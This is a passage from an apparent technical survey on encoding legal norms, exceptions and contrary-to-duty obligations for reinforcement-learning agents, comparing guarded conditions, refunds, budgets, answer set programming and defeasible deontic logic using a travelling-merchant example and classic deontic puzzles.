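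Strong permissions can also limit what a lawmaker may prohibit in future, and costs cannot reproduce this use. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre called such permissions *dynamic*, and distinguished them from *static* permissions, which follow from the existing obligations plus an explicit permission. If a code explicitly permits felling pines, it dynamically permits felling trees, because a ban on felling trees would also ban felling pines. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) extends this account to a family of related logics. A dynamic permission can matter before any prohibition exists, but it would not change an agent's costs at that point, because there would be no cost for it to reduce. The discussion below covers only strong permissions that make exceptions to a norm in force.

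### Guarded conditions and refunds

One way to encode an exception is to write it into the condition of the norm. In their 2022 paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues replace the obligation O(p) and a strong permission to do otherwise when q holds with the single obligation O(p|¬q). The condition ¬q acts as a guard that switches the obligation off whenever the exception applies. If the merchant may cut wood only when it carries none, the guarded ban has the violation specification

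◇(at_tree ∧ has_wood ∧ extract).

The alternative, from the 2024 paper by Neufeld and colleagues, leaves the ban as it is and adds an *exception specification*, a formula that becomes true when the agent uses the permission. A second automaton follows this formula and pays the agent a positive reward, which refunds the penalty. Their "environmentally friendly" normative system consists of two pairs:

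- ◇(at_tree ∧ extract), with a reward of −100
- ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood), with a reward of +100

Both automata return to their initial states after they fire. The table applies the two encodings to an invented trace, and the guarded ban also carries a penalty of 100.

| Step | True propositions | Penalty | Refund | Penalty minus refund | Guarded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at_tree, extract | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
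| 2 | at_danger, attack, has_wood, fight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | at_tree, has_wood, extract | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | at_danger, attack, has_wood, unload | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | at_tree, extract | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the cut at step 3 costs anything. At step 4 the merchant hands its wood to the bandits, so the permission applies again at step 5. The norm limits how much wood the merchant carries when it reaches a tree, not how many trees it fells.

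The resets matter even more here than for a plain prohibition. Without them, both automata would stay in their final states after step 1. The penalty of 100 and the refund of 100 would then cancel at every later step, so the merchant could cut any number of trees with no net penalty.

After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant in the 2024 experiment cut wood exactly once, which was the most profitable way to comply. The 2022 paper used guarded conditions for an earlier version of the same case. The ban at first covered only picking up wood, and on the best compliant route the merchant still felled trees whose wood it could not take, because felling alone earned a small reward. Neufeld and colleagues then extended the ban to felling and added a rule that whoever may pick up wood may also fell a tree. On the new best compliant route, the merchant took wood from a single tree. The researchers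 picked these routes by hand from those that satisfied the formulas, so only the 2024 result shows an agent learning the exception from costs.

### When the two encodings agree

Neufeld and colleagues do not compare the two encodings, but a few lines of algebra are enough. Let vₜ be 1 if the violation automaton fires at step t and 0 otherwise, and define eₜ in the same way for the exception automaton and gₜ for the automaton of the guarded ban. With a penalty r and a refund r′, the two encodings add these amounts to the agent's reward at step t:

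- refund: −r·vₜ + r′·eₜ
- guarded condition: −r·gₜ

In the wood example, vₜ is 1 when the merchant cuts wood, eₜ is 1 when it cuts wood while carrying none, and gₜ is 1 when it cuts wood while carrying some. Every cut falls into one of the last two cases, so vₜ − eₜ = gₜ at every step. If r′ = r, the two encodings give identical rewards on every trace, so the same policies are optimal under any discount factor.

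The argument depends on three conditions: the exception automaton fires only at steps where the violation automaton also fires, it fires once for each penalty it is meant to cancel, and the refund equals the penalty. The experiment met all three. In the 2025 paper, Neufeld and colleagues compute a penalty of 88.1 for cutting wood and give the exception the same weight with its sign reversed. They could not have computed the refund the same way, because their method for finding weights allows only positive values.

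The last condition leaves the most room for error. On the small map used earlier for hand calculation, cutting the wood is worth 143.04 before any penalty and leaving the tree alone is worth 75.37. A penalty of 110 lowers the value of cutting to 70.87, so the ban works. If the merchant has permission to cut, any refund above about 6.86 makes cutting the better choice again. The merchant therefore still cuts on this map if the refund is somewhat too small, though such a refund might discourage a permitted act that is only slightly profitable. A refund that is too large rewards the agent for using its permission.

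### Three ways a refund can fail

Breaking either of the other two conditions can do more damage. The following cases are invented, but they add only a little to the merchant's norms.

**Overlapping permissions.** Suppose the merchant may also cut any diseased tree, and the designer adds a second exception specification with its own refund of 100. A merchant that carries no wood and cuts a diseased tree now pays 100 and gets back 200. This net gain of 100 adds to the 50 points for extracting wood, so diseased trees become the most rewarding to cut. In general, the merchant gains 100(k − 1) from an act that k permissions cover. This mistake is easy to make when encoding legal texts. The Australian credit law also lists further exceptions for people without a licence, and if a licensed lender met the terms of one of these too, two refunds would leave the lender 2,000 penalty units in credit.

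A guarded condition avoids the problem. The ban applies when the merchant carries wood and the tree is healthy, and the number of exceptions that hold at once makes no difference. Ranking the permissions fixes the problem for refunds. In the sequences that Governatori and colleagues describe, a later permission takes effect only if the logic has refuted all the earlier ones. For refunds, the specification for diseased trees would include has_wood, so that it fires only when the permission for merchants without wood does not.

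In the 2025 paper, a designer can suspend a norm in a trained agent by setting its weight to zero. Neufeld and colleagues used this to suspend the permission to cut wood for the first 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second once the permission applied, and obeyed the ban from then on. Suspending the permission was safe because the ban still worked without it.

Suspending the ban but leaving the refund in place would be unsafe, because a merchant without wood would then earn 88.1 points for every cut. Suppose a tree stands far off the road, and fetching its wood brings in 150 points but means giving up 200 points in other earnings. With no norms, the merchant would lose 50 points by making the detour, so it would stay on the road. With the ban lifted and the refund still active, it would gain 38.1 points, so it would make the detour and cut the tree.

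The remedy is to link the two weights so that suspending a prohibition also suspends its exceptions. A guarded condition does this automatically because it makes the exception part of the prohibition.

In the earlier example, the merchant incurs a penalty of 50 for failing to reach the market before sundown. A permission to be late after stopping to help an injured traveller can be encoded as a refund of 50, given when the merchant helps. If it helps at step 3 and the sun sets at step 20, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the refund is worth 50 × 0.9³ ≈ 36.45 and the penalty only 50 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 6.08, so the merchant gains about 30 points by helping and arriving late. If it helps and still arrives on time, it keeps the whole 36.45 because there is no penalty to cancel.

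The error is in the other direction if the refund comes after the penalty. Suppose the merchant must prove that it helped by showing a note from the traveller, and does so at step 30. The refund is then worth about 2.12, which leaves the merchant with a net penalty of about 3.96 for a lateness that the norms permit. A refund of 50/0.9¹⁰, or about 143, would cancel the penalty exactly, but only for a delay of ten steps, so no fixed refund can do this when the delay varies.

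A guarded violation specification avoids both errors:

◇(at_home ∧ ((¬at_market ∧ ¬help) U sundown)).

The violation formula is true if the merchant is at home at some step and sundown then comes before the merchant has visited the market or helped a traveller. Its automaton imposes the penalty at sundown or not at all. A separate refund could achieve the same result, but its automaton would have to remember that the merchant had helped a traveller, check that the merchant had not reached the market, and wait until sundown to issue the refund, so it would repeat almost everything the penalty automaton does.

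Neufeld and colleagues define refunds only for exceptions to immediate obligations, where the penalty and refund occur at the same step, so the deadline problem does not affect their experiments. It would affect any extension of the method that handled exceptions to deadlines by refunding the penalty when the excuse arises.

### Exceptions to exceptions

Despite their advantages, guarded conditions are harder to maintain. Neufeld and colleagues call writing every exception into a norm "tedious, but not impossible". A ban with ten exceptions needs a condition with ten negated parts, and each new exception means rewriting the ban. An exception can also have exceptions. If a merchant without wood may cut a tree, but not in a nature reserve, the condition has_wood in the guarded ban becomes has_wood ∨ in_reserve. After a few such changes, a reader may struggle to match the formula with the legal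 text it came from.

The growth affects the formula, not the agent's learning problem. The guarded ban still depends only on the current step, so its automaton has two states no matter how long the condition gets. The agent needs access to any new labels, but it needs them under either encoding.

Refunds keep one formula for each norm in the text. To handle the nature reserve, the designer can add a third pair, ◇(at_tree ∧ extract ∧ ¬has_wood ∧ in_reserve) with a reward of −100, without changing the first two. A merchant without wood who cuts a tree in the reserve then receives −100, +100 and −100, for a total of −100. This works because the new pair applies only where the permission does.

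The advantage shrinks once permissions overlap. With ten permissions, there are 45 pairs to check for overlap. Ranking all ten to prevent double refunds would add one negated condition to the second permission's specification, two to the third's, and so on, for a total of 45, compared with ten in the guarded ban. If the designer later changes the penalty, all ten refunds must change too.

Some methods combine the readability of separate norms with the safety of a guarded condition. For example, the program that generated the wood formulas in the 2022 paper takes the prohibition and its exceptions as separate rules and lets the exceptions defeat the prohibition where they apply. A designer can then edit the rules instead of the long conditions, but must rerun the program after each change.

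### Refunds under a budget

A refund is a negative cost. When costs are penalties, the agent maximises a single sum, so it makes no difference whether a term enters as a cost or as a reward, but with a budget the designer has to decide which terms count towards the limit.

If the exception is a separate refund, the violation automaton fires at every cut, permitted or not. Counting only those firings would be a mistake, because a budget of zero would forbid the merchant to use its permission. The theorem in the 2025 paper has the same limitation. It concerns only how often each violation automaton fires, and a merchant minimises that number for the wood ban by never cutting wood. With the guarded ban, permitted cuts are not counted, so the theorem describes what the norms require.

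The designer could instead apply the budget to the difference vₜ − eₜ. As long as every refund cancels a penalty at the same step, this difference is 0 or 1 and equals the guarded cost. A refund with no matching penalty makes the difference negative, which can offset the cost of a real violation. For example, if cutting the diseased tree without carrying wood triggers one penalty and two refunds, it has a cost of 1 − 2 = −1. If the merchant then cuts a healthy tree while carrying wood, which no permission covers, its total cost before discounting is 0. The merchant has then broken the norm while staying within a budget of zero, which would normally rule out every violation.

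Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning defines costs as non-negative. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the agent's state and penalises the agent heavily once the budget falls below zero. It assumes that costs are never negative, so a total that goes over the limit can never come back under it, and keeping the final total within the budget is the same as keeping it there at every step. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) makes the same assumption and rules out actions whose lowest possible expected future cost exceeds the remaining budget. Refunds that cancel a cost within the same step satisfy the assumption, but late or duplicate refunds do not.

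Negative costs make sense for some resources. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) uses them to represent refuelling stations on a car's route. The paper requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment and with certainty, since a car cannot run on fuel it will buy later. Fuel from different stations is interchangeable. Norms are different, because a permitted act does not earn anyone the right to commit a forbidden one.

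Stricter budgets limit this trade but don't prevent it. With a budget of zero under McMahan and Zhu's rule, the merchant cannot cut the healthy tree first, because its running total would rise to 1. It can still cut the diseased tree first and then use the credit to cut the healthy one. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) limits the expected future cost after every history that the agent might reach. Low costs earlier cannot offset high costs later, so a merchant that has already collected its credit cannot use it. But a merchant may be able to commit the violation first if enough credit lies ahead, because the refunds lower its expected future cost. Neither paper deals with norms, and neither rule was designed to catch faulty refunds.

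The guarded condition is the safer encoding for a budget. Its cost is never negative, so a permitted act leaves the budget unchanged, and a budget of zero still means the agent must not break the norm.

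## Contrary-to-duty obligations

A contrary-to-duty obligation adds a further duty when a norm is broken and leaves the cost of the violation in place. It differs from a strong permission, which removes the cost of an act because the act breaks no norm. For example, people who break a promise should apologise, and borrowers who return a book late must pay a fine, but neither the apology nor the fine makes the original conduct right.

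Such duties are common in law. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives an example in which one party's violation creates a duty for another. If a notified body, an organisation that checks AI systems against the Act's requirements, fails in its obligations, the authority that oversees it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

Contrary-to-duty obligations differ from exceptions, as Hatschka and colleagues show with a puzzle about a cottage. The cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside rule is an exception, so a fence there incurs no penalty. A white fence inland still incurs a penalty because it breaks the first rule, though it is less bad than a fence of another colour. Treating the rule about white fences as an exception would wrongly remove that penalty.

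### Chisholm's and Forrester's puzzles

Roderick Chisholm (1963), in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*, described a man, whom later writers call Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

All four sentences could be true together, and none seems to follow from the others. The difficulty is to write them in a logic that preserves both properties. Standard deontic logic, the best-known system, adds the operator O to ordinary logic. Three of its principles matter here:

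- Distribution: O(p → q) and O(p) together imply O(q).
- No conflicts: O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.
- Inheritance: if p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q).

Let g stand for going and t for telling. The closest translation of the four sentences is O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. The first two formulas imply O(t) by distribution, and the last two imply O(¬t) by ordinary logic. Jones must therefore both tell and not tell, which the second principle rules out.

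In this translation, O covers the whole conditional in the second sentence but only its second half in the third. This translation produces a contradiction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* shows that giving both sentences the same form makes one of them redundant. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from the first by inheritance, because g logically implies "if not g, then anything". For the same reason, O(g) would imply that if Jones does not go, he ought to burn his neighbours' house down. If the second sentence becomes g → O(t) instead, it follows from the fourth, because a conditional with a false first half is true in ordinary logic.

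Allowing conflicting obligations does not help much. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that a single conflict would then make everything both obligatory and forbidden. It also describes the "pragmatic oddity". Suppose you ought to keep a promise, you will break it, and you ought to apologise if you break it. The logic combines the two duties into a single duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

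James Forrester's 1984 puzzle, known as the gentle murder, needs fewer sentences. Doe ought not to kill his mother. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently. He kills her, so he ought to kill her gently. Killing someone gently implies killing them, so by inheritance he ought to kill her, which contradicts his obligation not to. Attaching times to the obligations does not help here, because the killing and the gentle killing are the same act, though it might help with Jones, whose telling and going are separate acts.

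Logicians have mostly responded by treating O(q|p) as basic instead of building it out of O and "if". They disagree about when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one. *Factual detachment* allows inferring O(q) from O(q|p) and the fact p, and *deontic detachment* allows inferring it from O(q|p) and the duty O(p). Accepting both without restriction brings back the contradiction about Jones.

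Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 that O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best situations where p holds. This reading requires only a ranking of situations from best to worst, which costs can supply.

### Why a single formula is not enough

Temporal logic avoids the contradiction, because its formulas describe conduct and contain no operator for "ought". It has its own version of the redundancy, however. Let p be the forbidden act and q the act that becomes obligatory if p happens. The natural compliance specification for the pair is

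□¬p ∧ □(p → q),

A ban on p, with a secondary duty to do q if p happens, can be written in temporal logic as "never p, and whenever p, then q". If p never happens, the second half is automatically true, so the whole formula is equivalent to □¬p and the secondary duty has no effect. Once p has happened, the formula is false whether or not q follows.

The duty is still lost when the formula is negated. The violation specification, ◇p ∨ ◇(p ∧ ¬q), is equivalent to ◇p, so its automaton, with resets, registers one cost for each p, whether the killing is gentle or brutal.

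In their 2022 paper on safe reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues prove in general that if a normative system contains a primary duty and a contrary-to-duty obligation triggered by violating it, removing the contrary-to-duty obligation leaves the specification of full compliance unchanged. They also consider *weak compliance*, which tolerates a violation if the agent then does what the contrary-to-duty obligation requires. Under mild conditions, the primary duty is redundant for weak compliance.

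Weak compliance suits the fictional privacy act discussed earlier, in which destroying illegally collected data without reading it is a legal defence. It does not suit the gentle murder example, because it would permit any murder committed gently.

The 2022 version of the Travelling Merchant shows both failures. Its "pacifist" norms require the merchant to stay out of dangerous areas and, if it is in one, to negotiate by handing over its goods. The program that builds formulas from norms returned a specification equivalent to □¬at_danger. Every road from home leads through danger, so the merchant could not leave. To get weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues then removed the primary duty. The best route that satisfied the new formula went through both dangerous areas, including the avoidable one.

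The same limitation affects more recent methods. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) note in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that a 2024 method for neural networks could not handle contrary-to-duty obligations because it imposes one temporal formula on the agent.

Some numerical schemes have a similar defect. Alcaraz considers multiplying the agent's reward by zero whenever it violates a norm. An agent that had broken its primary duty would then lose no further reward by ignoring the secondary one, because its reward would already be zero.

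### A separate charge for each norm

The normative restraining bolt avoids the collapse because it assigns a separate cost to violating each norm instead of joining the norms into one formula. For the gentle murder, the specifications are ◇kill and ◇(kill ∧ ¬gentle). With weights w and v, not killing costs 0, killing gently costs w, and killing brutally costs w + v. These costs rank the outcomes correctly for any positive weights.

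Forrester's contradiction does not arise either. It depends on inferring "he ought to kill" from "he ought to kill gently". Assigning gentle killing a lower cost does not support that inference, because every outcome that includes a killing still costs at least w.

Separate charges also suit rules that involve several parties. In the AI Act example, an agent acting for the authority would need a charge for failing to sanction a notified body, but not for the notified body's own failure.

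In Chisholm's puzzle, let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights of the first three sentences. The fourth is a fact and has no cost.

| Outcome | Violated norms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jones goes and tells | none | 0 |
| Jones goes without telling | 2 | w₂ |
| Jones stays and does not tell | 1 | w₁ |
| Jones stays but tells them he is coming | 1 and 3 | w₁ + w₃ |

No norm is redundant, since removing any one of them changes the cost of some outcome. Positive weights are enough to make going and telling the best outcome, and to make staying and saying nothing better than staying after a false announcement.

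The rank of going without telling depends on the weights. It is second if w₂ < w₁, third if w₁ < w₂ < w₁ + w₃, and last if w₂ > w₁ + w₃.

This matters if, say, the telephone is out of order and Jones cannot contact his neighbours. He should then go anyway if w₂ is less than w₁, and stay at home if it is greater. Someone who thinks that help is welcome even from an unexpected visitor will set w₂ below w₁, while someone whose neighbours might shoot one may prefer to set it above.

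On Hansson's reading, Chisholm's sentences require only that the best outcome includes going, that the best outcome with going includes telling, and that the best outcome without going excludes telling. Apart from ties, exactly three rankings of the four outcomes meet these conditions, and they are the same three that positive weights can produce. The norms do not determine which of these rankings to use, so the designer has to choose, but any positive weights are consistent with the norms.

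### When the telling comes before the going

The table compares finished outcomes, but an automaton has to register violations as events happen. Jones would normally telephone before setting out, when nobody can yet tell whether he will actually go.

Specifications that consider only one step at a time can penalize correct behavior. Suppose norm 2 has the specification ◇(go ∧ ¬tell) and norm 3 has ◇(tell ∧ ¬go), and Jones calls at nine and leaves at ten. Norm 3's formula becomes true at nine, when he tells without going, and norm 2's becomes true at ten, when he goes without telling. Jones therefore incurs both costs even though he has done everything right.

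The solution is to write all three norms as achievement obligations, which require something to happen before a deadline. Suppose the neighbours need help before noon, and let *go* be true from the moment Jones sets out.

| Norm | In force from | Required | Deadline | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dawn | go | noon | ◇(dawn ∧ (¬go U noon)) |
| 2 | dawn | tell | go | ◇(dawn ∧ (¬tell U go)) |
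| 3 | tell | go | noon | ◇(tell ∧ (¬go U noon)) |

The deadline of norm 2 is Jones's departure. If he never leaves, the deadline never arrives, so he cannot violate the norm. Norm 3 has become "once he has told them, he must go before noon". The wording differs from Chisholm's third sentence, but Jones violates both on the same mornings, those on which he announces a visit and does not make it.

Each automaton now remembers what it needs. The one for norm 2 is active from dawn until Jones calls, and the one for norm 3 is active from the call until he leaves. The costs on four possible mornings are:

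| Morning | Norm 1 | Norm 2 | Norm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls at nine, leaves at ten | none | none | none |
| Leaves at ten without calling | none | w₂ at ten | none |
| Neither calls nor leaves | w₁ at noon | none | none |
| Calls at nine, never leaves | w₁ at noon | none | w₃ at noon |

The totals match the earlier table. The false announcement incurs its cost at noon, when it turns out to be false. Because the product MDP includes the automata's states, Q-learning can propagate this cost back to the call at nine.

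Discounting does not change the fixed parts of the ranking. Going and telling still has zero cost, and the costs of norms 1 and 3 fall at the same moment, so a false announcement always costs more than silence. But discounting can change the order of the other two options, going unannounced and staying silently. Suppose w₁ is 100, w₂ is 60, the only bus leaves three steps from now, noon is ten steps away, and γ is 0.9. Going unannounced then has a discounted cost of about 43.7 and staying silently about 34.9, so staying ranks first, although going would rank first without discounting.

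### The pacifist merchant

The 2024 paper by Neufeld and colleagues tests separate charges on a new version of the pacifist merchant. Its two norms are F(at_danger) and O(unload|at_danger ∧ attack), and its restraining bolt consists of two pairs:

- ◇at_danger, with a reward of −5
- ◇(at_danger ∧ attack ∧ ¬unload), with a reward of −120

The merchant could have avoided every penalty by never leaving home, so the experimenters made it keep moving towards the market, which forced it through the first dangerous area. After 5,000 training episodes, it handed over its goods when bandits attacked it there. Further on, it took a safe road instead of a richer one through the second dangerous area. It had obeyed the primary duty where it could, and the secondary duty where it could not avoid violating the primary one. Neither of the single formulas from 2022 had produced this behaviour.

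The penalty for entering a dangerous area is small and the penalty for keeping the goods there is large, even though the first norm is the primary duty. Each penalty is meant to outweigh what the merchant gains from the violation, and fighting saves its whole cargo, so deterring it takes a large penalty. A merchant that fights in a dangerous area incurs both penalties, so its total penalty is always higher than that of a merchant that surrenders its goods there.

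By the paper's definitions, the 5-point penalty applies to every step inside a dangerous area, because at_danger is true throughout. A merchant that unloads and then walks out spends two steps there and loses 10 points, while one that fights and then walks out loses 130.

A penalty of 120 will not always be enough to enforce the secondary duty. If goods sold for 100 points each, as on the small map used earlier, surrendering two of them would forfeit 200 points of sales, so before discounting the merchant would do better to fight. Alcaraz objects more generally that if rewards have no upper limit, no penalty can guarantee that a violation never yields more reward than compliance. Even the computed weights in the 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues hold only for a particular environment.

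It is also unclear how much of the merchant's caution in the second area was due to the 5-point penalty. In this version of the game, the merchant loses points for unloading anywhere but the market, so the duty to surrender its goods already gives it a reason to avoid danger. The 2022 route through both areas suggests that the primary duty does matter, but that version did not deduct points for unloading elsewhere, and the researchers had picked the route by hand. A run with only the 120-point penalty would settle the question, but the 2024 paper does not report one.

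Without the resets, a merchant forced through the first area would have no reason to avoid the second, because it would lose 5 points on every later step whether or not it was in danger. It would even do better on the dangerous road if that road were shorter, because it would lose another 5 points for each extra step on the safe one. Similarly, a merchant that had fought once would lose 120 points on every later step and could fight again without further penalty.

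### Weak constraints

Hatschka and colleagues also handle contrary-to-duty obligations by minimising the cost of violations, but they use a logic program instead of automata. In *answer set programming*, the programmer writes rules and a solver looks for *answer sets*, consistent collections of statements that satisfy the rules. A *weak constraint* is a condition that an answer set should avoid if possible, and it has a weight and a level. The solver picks the answer sets with the lowest total weight of violated weak constraints at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to break ties.

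All their encodings share a core. For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden, and whether the agent does it. Strict rules exclude any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to do something obligatory or does something forbidden. Weak constraints at the lowest level add a penalty of 1 for each obligation or prohibition, to avoid needless ones. Each norm is then added to this core as a weak constraint. An ordinary duty to do *a* penalizes answer sets in which *a* is not obligatory. A contrary-to-duty obligation to do *b* if *a* is not done penalizes answer sets in which the agent does not do *a* and *b* is not obligatory.

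The paper works through three puzzles. In Ross's paradox, standard deontic logic infers from "you ought to post the letter" that you ought to post it or burn it, which makes burning it look like a way to comply. The program gives two answer sets, and neither contains an obligation to burn the letter. In Plato's dilemma, a mother has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take her child to hospital. The emergency is at a higher level than the promise, and the only answer set contains the obligation to help the child. In the cottage puzzle, no answer set requires the fence to be white when the cottage is by the sea and has a fence, and the other combinations tested also gave the expected results.

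The paper lists Chisholm's and Forrester's puzzles without working them through, but its patterns are simple enough to apply by hand. If each of the three norms about Jones has weight 1 at level 2 and nothing is known about his conduct, the best answer set makes going and telling obligatory, and he does both. If the program also contains the fact that he does not go, every answer set has a cost of at least 1 at level 2, and the best one forbids telling. Similarly, in Forrester's puzzle, given that Doe kills, the program makes killing gently obligatory but does not derive an obligation to kill, because the core has no inheritance principle.

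A drawback of the encoding is that once Jones stays at home, the program no longer lists going as obligatory, because the core excludes answer sets in which the agent neglects an obligation. Only the cost of 1 shows that he should have gone. If an exception had released him from the duty, the list of obligations would be the same and only the cost would differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about another family of logics. A solution should distinguish a violated obligation from an overridden one.

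The method also chooses an action one moment at a time, whereas a restraining bolt adds up costs over a whole trace. Hatschka and colleagues used their program to filter the moves of a trained Pac-Man. One set of rules forbade him to eat the blue ghost, forbade him to eat the orange one unless he had already eaten a ghost, and required him to stop for one move after eating any ghost. The exception depends on the past, which an automaton would record in its state, but their software had to add a reminder to every later answer set once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost.

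Over 1,000 games, this Pac-Man ate about 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones, compared with 13 and 18 under the plain vegan rule. The exception would lead us to expect a shift in this direction. However, the results are weak evidence about secondary duties, because the duty to stop can have arisen only about 45 times and the results do not include how often Pac-Man obeyed it.

Some researchers encode norms in answer set programming without weights. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025) translate obligations into hard constraints, which exclude every situation that breaks them, and report that this resolves the old paradoxes. Hard constraints can define which situations are acceptable, but they do not rank the unacceptable ones, and an agent that has already broken a norm needs that ranking.

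### What Jones ought to do now

The main objection to all these cost schemes is that they rank outcomes without deriving any obligations. A deontic logic should be able to conclude that Jones, having stayed at home, ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming, but the table of costs contains no such statement. According to a list of requirements from José Carmo and Andrew Jones, reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a good formalisation should keep the sentences consistent and independent, represent the fact that a violation has occurred, and allow one to derive both what ought ideally to happen and what ought actually to happen. Separate charges keep the sentences consistent and independent, and the automata record violations, but the schemes do not allow one to derive either kind of obligation.

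One view is that after a violation, an agent ought to take the best remaining action. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (Saint Croix and Thomason, 2014) illustrates this with a card game. A queen lies on the left and a two on the right, and Jones picks a card in each of two rounds. He wins $500 for picking the queen both times, nothing for picking it only in the first round, $250 for picking it only in the second, and $350 for never picking it. At the start he ought to pick the queen. If he picks the two instead, the most he can still win is $350, so he ought to pick the two again in the second round.

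This example restates Chisholm's puzzle with monetary payoffs. Picking the queen in the first round corresponds to going, and picking it in the second corresponds to telling. Subtracting each payoff from $500 gives the costs in the table, with w₁ = 150, w₂ = 500 and w₃ = 100.

Saint Croix and Thomason conclude that "ought" depends on which options are still open. In a product MDP, the current state determines these options. An action can then count as obligatory if every alternative has a higher expected cost from that state onwards. Once the last bus has left, silence has cost w₁ for Jones and a false announcement has cost w₁ + w₃, so he ought to stay silent. Before the bus leaves, he can still avoid every cost by announcing that he will come and then going.

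The timing also answers another objection. Some philosophers hold that a secondary duty should take effect only once the violation of the primary one is settled, not when someone is merely going to break it. On this view, as long as Jones can still go, he ought to go and to tell his neighbours that he is coming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Carmo and Jones's own logic on this ground, because the logic lets people exchange a duty to keep a promise for a duty to apologise by deciding to break it. The state of an MDP normally contains what has happened, not what the agent intends, so a decision to stay at home does not affect which duty applies until the bus has gone. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, because before the deadline the lowest-cost course is to keep the promise, afterwards it is to apologise, and at no point is it to do both.

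The reply works only if the comparison leaves out the agent's ordinary rewards. Suppose w₁ is 150 and staying at home earns Jones 200 points. The policy that maximises reward minus penalties is then to stay and keep quiet, even while the bus is waiting. Jones will follow that policy even though he ought to go. The separate Q-functions in the 2025 paper by Neufeld and colleagues allow penalties to be compared alone.

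The comparison should also be between actions rather than arbitrary statements. If the agent posts the letter in every minimum-cost outcome, then "the agent posts or burns the letter" is also true in every such outcome, and Ross's paradox arises again. Comparing actions can avoid this because an agent's list of actions can include posting and burning without including "posting or burning".

After the bus has left, every option includes the cost w₁, so ranking the options does not show that Jones should have gone. Anyone who needs to know this, for instance to decide whether he owes his neighbours an apology, must check the record of violations as well as the ranking.

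## Finding violations with defeasible deontic logic

Someone has to write every violation specification, which takes a few minutes for one ban with one exception. When a code has dozens of rules that refer to one another, the writer has to do most of the legal reasoning before there is any automaton. Governatori made this objection to temporal formulas. The alternative is to give the rules, more or less as they appear in the legal text, to a theorem prover that determines at each step whether an action breaks any of them.

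The logic most often used for this with learning agents is *defeasible deontic logic*. "Defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion.

### Rules, defeaters and "counts as"

A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a *superiority relation*, a list of pairs of rules in which the first beats the second if they conflict. There are three kinds of rule, and Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, illustrates them with birds:

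- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions: sparrow → bird.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something speaks against it: bird ⇒ fly.
- A defeater (⇝) can only block a conclusion: penguin ⇝ ¬fly.

The defeater stops the inference that a penguin flies because it is a bird. It does not prove that penguins can't fly.

The letter after a rule's arrow shows what kind of rule it is. A rule marked O has an obligation as its conclusion, so red_light ⇒O stop means that one must stop at a red light. A rule marked C is a constitutive norm ("X counts as Y"), and its conclusion is a fact.

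Constitutive norms can form chains. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) gave Pac-Man a single duty, to be benevolent. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and moving into the cell of a frightened ghost counts as eating it. Together these rules have the same effect as a ban on eating the blue ghost.

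To prove that p is obligatory, the prover looks for a strict or defeasible rule that concludes p and whose conditions all hold. It then tries to counter every rule that concludes ¬p, either by showing that one of the rule's conditions fails or by finding an applicable rule for p that is superior to it. If any opposing rule is left uncountered, the proof fails. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the theory.

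### A permission that defeats a prohibition

The merchant's wood ban and its exception become two rules:

- *ban*: at_tree ⇒O ¬extract
- *permit*: ¬has_wood ⇝O extract

Suppose the merchant stands at a tree and carries no wood. The prover checks whether cutting is forbidden by trying to prove that ¬extract is obligatory. The rule *ban* applies because at_tree is a fact. The only opposing rule, *permit*, also applies, and no rule for ¬extract is superior to it, so the proof fails and cutting is not forbidden. Cutting isn't obligatory either, because *permit* is a defeater and cannot establish a conclusion. If the merchant already carries wood, the condition of *permit* fails and cutting is forbidden.

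Encoding the nature reserve from the discussion of exceptions requires one more rule, *reserve*: at_tree ∧ in_reserve ⇒O ¬extract, and a statement that *reserve* is superior to *permit*. The first two rules do not change. When a merchant who has no wood is at a tree in the reserve, *reserve* overrides *permit*, and cutting is forbidden again.

Overlapping permissions do no harm here. If a second defeater allows the merchant to cut diseased trees, a merchant without wood at a diseased tree has two permissions. Both block the ban, but the effect is the same as blocking it once, so the merchant cannot collect two refunds. The designer must still decide whether *reserve* also beats the new permission. Unless the designer states that it does, anyone may cut diseased trees in the reserve.

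### The normative supervisor

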